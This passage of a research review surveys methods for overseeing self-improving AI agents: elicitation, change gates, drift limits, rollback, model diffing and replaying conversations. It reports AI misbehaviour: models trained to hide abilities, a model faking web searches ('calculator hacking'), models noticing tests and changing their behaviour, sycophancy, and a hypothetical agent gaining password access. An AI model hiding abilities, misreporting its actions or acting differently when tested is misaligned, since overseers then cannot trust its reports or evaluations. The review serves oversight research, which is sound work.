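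This remedy needs a judge that can solve the problem and an answer it can match exactly. On programming problems, the smallest judge did worse when it had to commit to its own solution first, because its solutions were mostly wrong. Zhou also deliberately kept the model's accuracy low by making it answer without reasoning. The gap between apparent and true accuracy can't exceed the error rate, and when the models could reason normally it was only 9 to 13 points. In a repeat with Gemma, three of five runs showed the effect.

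### Checking a low score

A sealed test can also give a score that is too low if the system could do much better with a different prompt, better tools or a little training. Elicitation means trying such changes to find out how well the system can do.

In Zhou's experiment, the Qwen model's score depended heavily on how it was prompted. It got 21% of the problems right when it had to answer briefly in a fixed format, but 93% when it worked out its own answers as a judge. Tools can make a similar difference; for example, the Mendel Gödel Machine's scaffold helped another Qwen model nearly double its score on a programming benchmark.

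Further training can bring out an ability that no prompt can, but it can also fail when a prompt would have worked. In Zhou's comparison run, two short rounds of training on correct answers raised accuracy by only about three points, because the model still had to answer in the same restrictive format. A team that tried only this training might have concluded that the model was close to its limit.

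When training raises a score, testers have to work out whether it revealed an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. They could train a model known to lack the ability on the same examples. If that model doesn't improve, the examples probably didn't teach much. The difference may not matter much to overseers, since an ability that anyone can add with 50 examples is nearly as worrying as one the model already has.

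A successful attempt proves that the system has the ability under those conditions, but a failed attempt proves much less. If testers try 100 times to make the coding agent find the passwords in a dummy system and it fails every time, its true success rate could still be about 3% per attempt. At that rate, someone who tried another 100 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. The testers also learn nothing about how the agent would perform with prompts and tools they did not use.

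The testers could measure their own skill on a known case, much as the company might plant faults to test its reviewers. One team trains several copies of a model to hide an ability they are known to have, and a second team tries to bring out the ability without knowing which copies have it. If the second team succeeds with nine copies out of ten, its failure to find an ability in the real agent is stronger evidence that the agent lacks it. That evidence is still weaker than the success rate suggests, because an ability that emerged through self-improvement may be hidden differently or may need a tool that nobody has built yet.

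### Tests as a gate on changes

A company can build such tests into the decision to accept a change. Argonne National Laboratory has an assistant that answers questions from users of its supercomputers. *AskALCF* (Jiang, Keceli and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system that reads the assistant's logs, diagnoses why an answer failed and sends the problem to whoever can fix it. For instance, missing documentation goes to one team and a failed search to another.

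To improve this diagnosis, a reviewer finds a recurring error and proposes one limited change to the rules or prompts. Before running it, the reviewer names the target cases that should improve and the control cases that should stay the same. The team accepts the change only if both predictions hold. Experts had labelled 150 past answers with the right diagnosis, and the team kept 52 of them out of the design work.

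The team accepted three changes and rejected nine. Agreement with the experts rose from 108 to 123 of the 150 answers, and from 35 to 40 of the 52 it had reserved. The second result is the better evidence, but the gain was only five answers. About two-thirds of the 150 had only one expert's label. When a later revision lowered agreement on the reserved answers from 72% to 66%, the team sensibly withdrew it, but this meant using the reserved answers to choose between versions.

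The team's most useful precaution was to test edits that should have no effect. After an edit that did not change a prompt's meaning, the diagnosis still changed for 9 of 171 answers in one trial and 11 in another. Only two answers changed in both trials, so the team could not simply exclude a few unstable cases.

A second experiment shows why this precaution matters. The assistant asked too many clarifying questions, so the team rewrote its instructions and replayed 288 user questions. With one model, the number that drew a clarifying question fell from 145 to 101. But running the old instructions again gave 128, so the real effect was closer to 27 than to 44. The team also counted the cases where the assistant should have asked and didn't. These rose from 4 to 9 with this model and from 17 to 24 with another, an increase that a gate would have missed if it measured only how often the assistant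 asked.

People approve every change in this system, and none of the knowledge updates it has drafted has reached the live assistant. Its results therefore show that experts can vet changes carefully at this pace. The system proposed 12 changes in the whole campaign, as many as AIDE² would have produced in about a day.

### Variation between runs

A single good run of a self-improving system is also weak evidence if an edit that should do nothing can change the results. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two methods in which an agent writes notes after each task and uses them later. They ran each method three times on three sets of web-browsing tasks, using GPT-5-mini.

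Without memory, an agent's best run on 180 tasks involving the software site GitLab beat its worst by 4.4 points. With a memory method called ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points, and on a smaller set of 48 tasks it was 10.4. Adding memory increased the spread in 17 of 24 comparisons. Three runs give only a crude estimate of the spread in any one comparison, but the overall pattern is what one would expect, since an agent that happens to fail an early task may write a bad note, which affects the next task and the notes that follow.

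The order of the tasks mattered more. In the benchmark's usual order, which starts with easy tasks, ReasoningBank beat the agent without memory by 1.5 points, a difference that could be due to chance. When the tasks were shuffled, the agents with memory scored 4.5 points lower than the one without. Some of their notes recommended methods that could not work, such as calling an API when the agent had only a web browser. Giving the agent clearer information when it wrote its notes recovered 31% of the loss.

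A sealed test of one finished agent would be valid for that agent but would give little evidence of what the same process will produce next time. To learn that, a company has to repeat the whole process and test each result. Chen and colleagues found that only 22% of the 90 studies had done so at least twice.

### Limits on drift

A gate can also run without a person. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, have a model revise its answers over as many as 20 cycles and compare each revision with the original. Their drift index is

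0.38 × meaning + 0.29 × distribution + 0.21 × structure + 0.12 × vocabulary,

where each term measures how far the answers have moved in that respect. Meaning, for example, is a distance between numerical summaries of the two texts, and distribution compares the spread of recent answers with the original spread. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights and the limit of 0.44 by comparing the index with people's judgements of whether a small set of answers had drifted.

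The process stops as soon as any of these happens:

- The index passes its limit.
- An answer breaks all of its explicit constraints, such as being valid code or not inventing facts.
- The estimated risk of losing earlier gains becomes too high.
- Quality changes by less than 0.01 for three cycles in a row.
- The process reaches the maximum number of cycles.

On 189 tasks, quality rose by 18.3% for code, 16.8% for mathematics and 3.8% for truthfulness. Average drift was between 0.32 and 0.35. The code and mathematics answers violated no constraints, but the truthfulness answers violated them 170 times, and more than half of those violations were fabrications.

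These results support the safeguards less than they appear to. Sahoo and colleagues ran no comparison without the safeguards, so nobody can tell whether they prevented anything. The model improved by receiving new prompts about the same task, with feedback based on a reference answer, so its gains were not on a held-out test. No change lasted beyond the task, so this was not self-improvement in this report's sense. The paper also contradicts itself on the share of tasks that settled within the limit, giving 27.5% in one place and 91.5% in another.

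A more basic problem is that the index measures how much answers have changed, not whether the change is bad. Suppose an answer scores 0.2 for meaning, 0.5 for distribution, 0.6 for structure and 0.3 for vocabulary, for a total of 0.38. If the model then presents the same content in a very different layout, structure rises to 1, the total becomes 0.47 and the process stops. Yet adding "not" to a safety instruction might barely change the index. Sahoo and colleagues also point out that the index measures distance from the original model, so it would not reveal a fault that the original model already had.

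### Putting a change back

A gate will sometimes let a bad change through, and a company then wants to reverse it. This is harder if the agent has already built on the change. Suppose the payment company discovers in week six that the search tool its agent rewrote in week three can find passwords. The engineers can restore the old tool in a minute, but that doesn't undo the three weeks of notes the agent wrote based on what the new tool found, or remove other tools it may have built that copy parts of the new one.

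*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, found little evidence on how to repair what an agent has derived from a bad change, or on whether the problem returns once the agent starts learning again. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker needs only one route to succeed, while a company undoing the damage has to check every place where the change may still have influence. The safest course may be to restore the whole agent, including its memory, to its state in week three, which is possible only if the company kept a complete copy. The agent would also lose everything good it has learned since then.

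### What nobody thought to test

The new search tool would pass every gate described here. It makes the agent better at payment work, so the score on sealed payment jobs goes up. REUSE could correctly certify that the improvement is real, and an independent grader would agree. In a procedure like AskALCF's, the target cases would improve and the control cases would stay the same, because the engineers would have drawn both from payment work. The agent's answers might not drift at all.

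Sun and colleagues suggest extending their framework to cover safety and cost as well as performance, and the company could add a sealed test of whether the agent can find passwords. The test would measure that ability reliably if the testers worked hard enough to elicit it. But someone has to think of testing for it first, and an agent that changes every week may next acquire an ability that nobody has thought to test for.

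## Comparing successive versions to find unexpected change

In a version comparison, the payment company looks for differences between two successive versions of its coding agent, such as last week's and this week's, without specifying in advance what they might be. It may therefore find an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

Similar scores do not mean there is little to find. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a tool that finds kinds of text on which one language model does better than another, found no correlation between the gap in two models' perplexity and the number of notable features that distinguished them. (Perplexity is the measure that OpenAI's chief scientist wants every laboratory to report.)

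### Comparing what two versions write

In "Supervising AIs Improving AIs", a research agenda written when GPT-4 was new, Pope worried about AI systems that choose or rewrite the training data for their successors. Suppose a model with a slight bias against some group of people removes texts it judges "factually implausible". It may remove more of the texts that favour the group, so the next model has a stronger bias and removes even more. Nobody can list every tendency that might grow this way.

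Pope proposed sampling text from the old and new versions, clustering the samples by meaning, and asking another model to label each cluster. If 90% of the texts in a cluster labelled "positive statements about geese" came from the new version, training had probably made the model more favourable to geese.

The later experiments, which Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, add a check on each reported difference:

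1. Collect prompts on many subjects and group similar ones together.
2. Have both versions answer them.
3. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of answers and ask it to describe how the versions differ.
4. Give a second model that description and some fresh answers, without revealing which version wrote them. It scores how well each answer fits the description of one version or the other.
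5. Keep the description if the scores separate the two versions better than chance would, allowing for the number of descriptions tested.
6. Have a model summarise the descriptions that survive.

They first tried this on a known change. They told a Gemini model to adopt one of 36 personas, then used prompts about the other 35 to compare it with the same model without the instruction. In all 144 runs, at least one surviving description matched the hidden persona. The test was fairly easy because they had picked personas that show up clearly in open-ended text.

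They then compared three small Llama models with modified versions. The table gives the average number of descriptions that survived.

| Change to the model | Persona prompts (135 groups) | Prompts about people and other subjects (50 groups) | Questions about misconceptions (15 groups) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
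| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | Under 1 |

The edited facts included one about Tirana, the capital of Albania. Afterwards, the model kept bringing the politics of Albania, Belarus and the USSR into unrelated answers, and it was more willing to justify harm or deception. A conventional test, which measured only how likely the model was to answer "yes" or "no", showed almost no change. The Harry Potter model had become vaguer and less accurate when completing sentences about other subjects, but the persona prompts revealed nothing.

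A surviving description helps to tell the versions apart, but parts of it may still be wrong. Pope and colleagues also warn that the method examines typical answers and can miss rare failures. Each description costs about $0.09, so describing all 200 groups in the table would cost roughly $18, which the payment company could easily afford every week.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, compared a similar method with one that runs both versions' answers through a third model and looks for differences in that model's internal activity. They used 1,000 real user prompts to find differences and another 500 to check them. Both methods detected that a model trained on risky financial advice had begun to give harmful advice, although it did so on only 3.4% of the checking prompts. Only the first method detected that the model's answers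 had shrunk from about 496 tokens (words or word fragments) to 68.

Neither method detected the assumption in a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, because the model never expressed it in its outputs on these prompts. Both methods instead reported shorter and poorer answers, which were real side effects of the training.

Comparing each version only with the one before it can also miss slow drift. Suppose a habit appears in 10% of the agent's answers and grows by two percentage points a week. A test with 500 prompts could not reliably distinguish 10% from 12%. After ten weeks the rate would be 30%, which would be obvious in a comparison with a saved copy of the first version. The company should compare each new version with an old one as well as with last week's.

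For the coding agent, the company would need to record commands as well as finished code. It could give both versions the same jobs in a copy of its systems and compare their behaviour. This might show that the new version explores folders outside the payment code and opens files that contain passwords. The company wouldn't need to have thought of testing for password access, but the jobs would have to give the agent an opportunity to look outside the payment code.

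### Having a model invent the tests

A new ability may not show up in response to ordinary prompts. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, Lu, Hu and Clune (2025) have one model, the "scientist", invent tasks for another, the "subject". The scientist sees a sample of earlier tasks and writes a new one as a short program that includes instructions and a way to score the result. It discards the task if it is too similar to existing ones. The subject then tries the task several times, and the system records consistent success as a capability and consistent failure as a weakness. At the end, the scientist writes a report.

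With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new tasks at about $0.10 each. The model solved one task, a logic riddle with 17 clues, but failed another that asked it to make three simple changes to a sentence in order. People judged 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. The automatic judge's scores mostly agreed with human scores (an F1 score of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement) but were slightly generous.

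Lu and colleagues also ran the saved tasks on a smaller Llama model, which did much worse on tasks with several steps. The payment company could compare two versions of its agent in the same way. It should also create new tasks for the new version, because tasks designed around the old one may be too easy to show what has improved.

The search was far from complete, since about a fifth of the scientist's proposals were still new after 5,000 rounds. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 was used as the scientist instead, it found 2,873 tasks for the same subject, many of them more creative. The automatic scores were also less reliable on very difficult tasks, where a new ability might first appear. The experiments used single text prompts rather than agents with tools, and a search limited to such prompts would not discover that the coding agent can map a computer system.

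### Replaying past conversations

Real conversations cover situations that neither people nor models would think to invent. OpenAI has tested a way of reusing them to predict how a new model will behave after release. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe it in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a user's message.
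2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Use an automated audit to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Use fixed AI graders to estimate how often each known kind occurs.
5. After release, apply the same graders to real traffic and compare.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and four GPT-5-series models. In 13 cases, the true rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by at least half between models. The replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused problems before. On average, the replay's estimates were off by a factor of 1.75.

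The replay looks less impressive when compared with a forecast that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, it was closer to the actual rate on 11 of 20 kinds of misbehaviour but no more accurate overall. It did better where rates had changed by at least half, coming closer on 8 of 11. Overseers care most about those cases but don't know in advance which ones they are.

The replay's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the true rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. The previous model's rate was 11.0, so assuming no change would have been much more accurate. Williams and colleagues trace most of this error to differences between the replay's software and the real product. But they also found that auditing replayed conversations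 would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared.

Replayed conversations also look like ordinary use. When asked to classify conversations, GPT-5.2 labelled about 5% of both real and replayed ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of traditional tests. This similarity makes a model less likely to detect a test and change its behaviour.

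Replaying an agent's work is harder, because its commands depend on files and services that may have changed. OpenAI had another model simulate the tools, using the original session, a copy of the code from that time and examples of past tool responses. When the simulator had all of these, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost the 50% expected from guessing. Without them, it chose the simulated one 11.6% of the time.

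The payment company could replay old jobs through its new agent in this way. But OpenAI looked only for misbehaviour, and a new skill that seemed harmless would not count as misbehaviour. The company would have to extend its audit to cover new abilities. Even then, old jobs may give the agent no reason to use an ability that its predecessor lacked.

### What a clean result rules out

Even a perfect audit can miss something rare. If a behaviour has a chance p of occurring in each of n independent samples, the chance of never seeing it is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

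p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Suppose the company checks 10,000 of its agent's jobs for a behaviour and finds no instances. It can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3 in 10,000. If the agent does 30,000 jobs a week, the behaviour could still occur up to nine times a week. To rule out a rate of one in a million with the same confidence, the company would need to check about three million jobs and find no instances.

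In practice, the limit is higher. If reviewers recognise the behaviour only half the time, the limit doubles from 3/n to 6/n. The samples also may not be independent. Running 100 jobs 100 times each gives 10,000 results, but if only an unusual kind of job triggers the behaviour, the company has effectively checked only 100 samples.

For OpenAI's audit of about 700,000 samples of real GPT-5.4 traffic, the 3/n rule would give a limit of about one in 233,000. Williams and colleagues claim to rule out new misbehaviour only above about one in 35,000, because they assumed that a new problem had to occur at least ten times for their audit to notice it, and they allowed for as many as ten new problems. The claim still depends on the audit never missing a problem that occurs ten times, and they had little evidence for that beyond calculator hacking, which was fairly common.

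Even a large sample can miss rare disasters. If a disaster happens once in ten million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including it. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and then correcting for this when estimating rates. This works only if people have some idea which situations are risky.

### Comparing the insides of two models

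The model's assumption that its user was a woman never appeared in its answers, but it might have been visible inside the model. Model diffing here means comparing the concepts that two models have learned, which researchers call features, though some researchers also use the term for comparing outputs. Weights usually change only slightly in later training, according to *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), but a small change can still have a large effect on behaviour, so comparing the weights themselves is little help.

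When a model reads a word, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. A tool called a sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a large dictionary of features. One entry might stand for apologies, for instance, and another for risky investments. In 2024, researchers introduced the crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for two models. Each feature then has a direction in each model, d_old and d_new. To see whether a feature is new, they calculate

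R = ‖d_new‖ / (‖d_new‖ + ‖d_old‖),

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. A value near 0.5 means that both models have the feature, and a value near 1 suggests that only the new one does. The researchers then read the texts that activate the feature most strongly. They can also "steer" the model by adding the feature to its activations and seeing how its answers change.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains that a crosscoder may label a concept as new when the old model already represents it through a combination of other features. A crosscoder may also overlook a narrow change, because it learns by rebuilding activations as accurately as possible and so uses most of its dictionary for common features that both models share.

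*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses the missed changes by also training the tool to predict the difference between the two models' activations. It reserves 80% of the dictionary for features that may differ between the models, and only those features can contribute to this prediction. The researchers tested it on ten models with one to nine billion weights and known changes, such as false beliefs, a secret word or a tendency to give harmful advice. In every setting, it found features that strengthened or weakened the changed behaviour when the researchers steered with them.

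These results are encouraging, but the researchers knew what each model had learned, which makes the right feature much easier to recognise. By default, they also included the data that had caused the change, although they report similar results without it.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compared models with different designs. The method reserved some features for each model alone, and one of these in a Qwen model controlled censorship and support for the Chinese Communist Party's positions. A Llama model had a feature for claims of American superiority, and an OpenAI model had one for refusing to reproduce copyrighted text. In a simulation where the right answer was known, the method found more of the features unique to one model than earlier crosscoders did, but it usually produced more false alarms.

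The largest model in either study has 20 billion weights. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much more capable model, to track changes during training in signs that the model recognised tests. This shows that the method can be useful on a leading model, but Anthropic was tracking a behaviour it had already identified. Jiralerspong and Bricken also suggest that model diffing could have caught the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update before release, though nobody has tested this. The evidence from large models is stronger for comparing outputs than for model diffing, because OpenAI checked its replay against real use of the GPT-5 series.

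Model diffing also would not find the coding agent's new skill if only its search tool had changed, because the model inside the agent would be the same in both versions. To see the difference, the company would have to compare how the two versions of the agent carry out tasks.

### Abilities that form before a score moves

Looking inside a model sometimes reveals an ability before any test does. The clearest examples come from early experiments on "grokking", in which a small network first memorises its training examples and much later learns to answer new ones. Power, Burda and colleagues described this in *Grokking* (2022). In one case, the network took roughly a thousand times as many training steps to do well on new examples as to memorise the old ones. Someone watching only its test score would have seen almost no change for most of that time, then rapid improvement.

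*Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) explains a sudden rise in a small network's test score. The researchers trained the network to add numbers that wrap around at 113, much as hours wrap around at 12. The finished network treated numbers as positions on a circle and added them by rotation. The researchers then went back to earlier stages of training and removed the parts of the calculation that used rotation. With those parts removed, the network's errors on its training examples grew steadily as training went on, which showed that it was relying more and more on this general method. Its test score stayed poor while memorised answers interfered, then rose sharply once training had removed most of them.

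The size of those errors is a progress measure, a quantity that changes gradually while an ability forms, even if the test score does not. But the researchers could define it only because they had already worked out how the finished network did addition, so nobody could build one this way for an unforeseen ability in a large model. A company that found a dangerous ability in one version could perhaps study how it worked and watch for it to form in the next version.

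A model may also have fully learned an ability that ordinary prompts do not bring out. In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024), Park, Okawa and colleagues trained small image generators on coloured shapes and left certain combinations out of the training data. At one stage of training, ordinary requests for a missing combination failed, but the researchers got the right picture by adjusting the model's internal representation of the request. Ordinary requests did not work until later in training.

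Researchers can use model diffing to look for something similar in language models. Kassem and colleagues take a feature that seems new and add it to the old model's activations. If the old model then shows the new behaviour, training probably made an existing ability easier to trigger rather than creating it. They cite a growing body of research finding that fine-tuning mostly works this way. An overseer who learned that the coding agent's new ability already existed in older versions would have to reconsider those versions too, since someone else might be able to trigger it in them.

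### False alarms

Just as useless edits can pass a test by luck, a search that tests many possible differences will report some that are not real. Madras, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control*, measured how often this happens when language models look for patterns in another model's behaviour. The false discovery rate is the average share of reported patterns that are not real. For the existing methods they tested, it ranged from 0.4 to 0.95. At 0.6, a list of 50 findings would contain about 30 false ones. (They studied single models, but a search for differences between versions faces the same problem.)

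Their first remedy is to spend half the available prompts on finding patterns and the other half on testing them. Each pattern gets an e-value, which is roughly how much money you would have if you had started with $1 and bet on the pattern being real. For 100 patterns and a false discovery rate of at most 10%, the procedure reports the k strongest patterns if each has an e-value of at least

100 / (0.1 × k) = 1,000 / k.

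A single pattern needs an e-value of 1,000, but ten patterns need only 100 each. The methods brought false discoveries down to about the intended level but also found 36% fewer true patterns on average. Madras and colleagues recover some of the missed patterns with DISCO, a method that lets the number of patterns tested depend on what the search finds along the way.

How strictly to filter the list of differences depends on how much work it takes to check each one. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that a safety audit should accept more false alarms because missing a real problem is worse. That makes sense if a quick automatic test can check each item. If an engineer needs half a day for each, 30 false alarms would take up 15 days, and she might start to ignore the list.

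The company can measure false alarms by comparing a version with itself, much as the AskALCF team ran its old instructions a second time. Any differences the method reports must then come from chance or from the method itself.

### Deciding which differences matter

Some differences between versions are real but don't matter. Kempf and colleagues compared two releases of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and found that the newer one used tables in 13.9% of answers, up from 0.7%, a change few overseers would mind. To rank such findings, the researchers had three language models rate how interesting each one was from 1 to 5, and they trust the order of the ratings more than the numbers. Pope had suggested telling a model what developers meant a change to do and asking it whether each difference fits that purpose.

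Either approach could go wrong with the coding agent. Suppose the comparison shows that the new version examines more folders before it edits a file. A model might rate this difference as dull, and the engineers might see it as a sign of care, especially since they wanted a better search tool. A security specialist would be more likely to ask which folders. If the list of differences is short, the company could have people from outside the team read all of it before anyone ranks it. It could also ask whether each difference was intended and what a malicious user could do with it.

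### Using differences to direct human correction

A list of differences could also help a company decide where to spend its limited time for human review. Pope and colleagues suggest using confirmed differences to decide what to test next, but they did not test whether this helps people correct a system, so what follows is a proposal.

In the earlier example, a problem behaviour occurred in ten of 100,000 episodes. Engineers who reviewed 5,000 episodes at random, and recognised the problem half the time they saw it, had about a 22% chance of catching it. Now suppose a comparison shows that the new agent opens files outside the payment code. The engineers search the logs and find 2,000 episodes where it does this, including eight of the ten problem episodes. If they read all 2,000, their chance of catching the problem rises above 99%, assuming they have an independent 50% chance of recognising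 it each time. Knowing what had changed might also help them recognise it.

They would still have time for 3,000 random reviews, which they should keep in case the comparison is misleading. In this example, if none of the ten episodes were among the 2,000, random review would still give them about a 14% chance of catching the problem, down from 22%. A useful comparison would make catching it almost certain.

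Once the engineers have found a problem, they would have to choose the right correction. If the agent has picked up a bad habit, they can reject examples of it and train on those rejections. If it has gained a dangerous ability, restoring the old search tool or restricting which files the agent can open may be safer because, as Gillen warns, training against examples could remove only the evidence of that ability.

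The company could test the proposal by making several copies of its agent and planting a different change in each. Two groups of engineers would review the copies for the same number of hours, but only one group would see the list of differences. Neither group would be told what had been planted. The company could then compare how many planted changes each group found and measure how many hours the group with the list wasted on false alarms. Some of the planted changes should be useful new skills that are also dangerous, because engineers are most likely to approve those.
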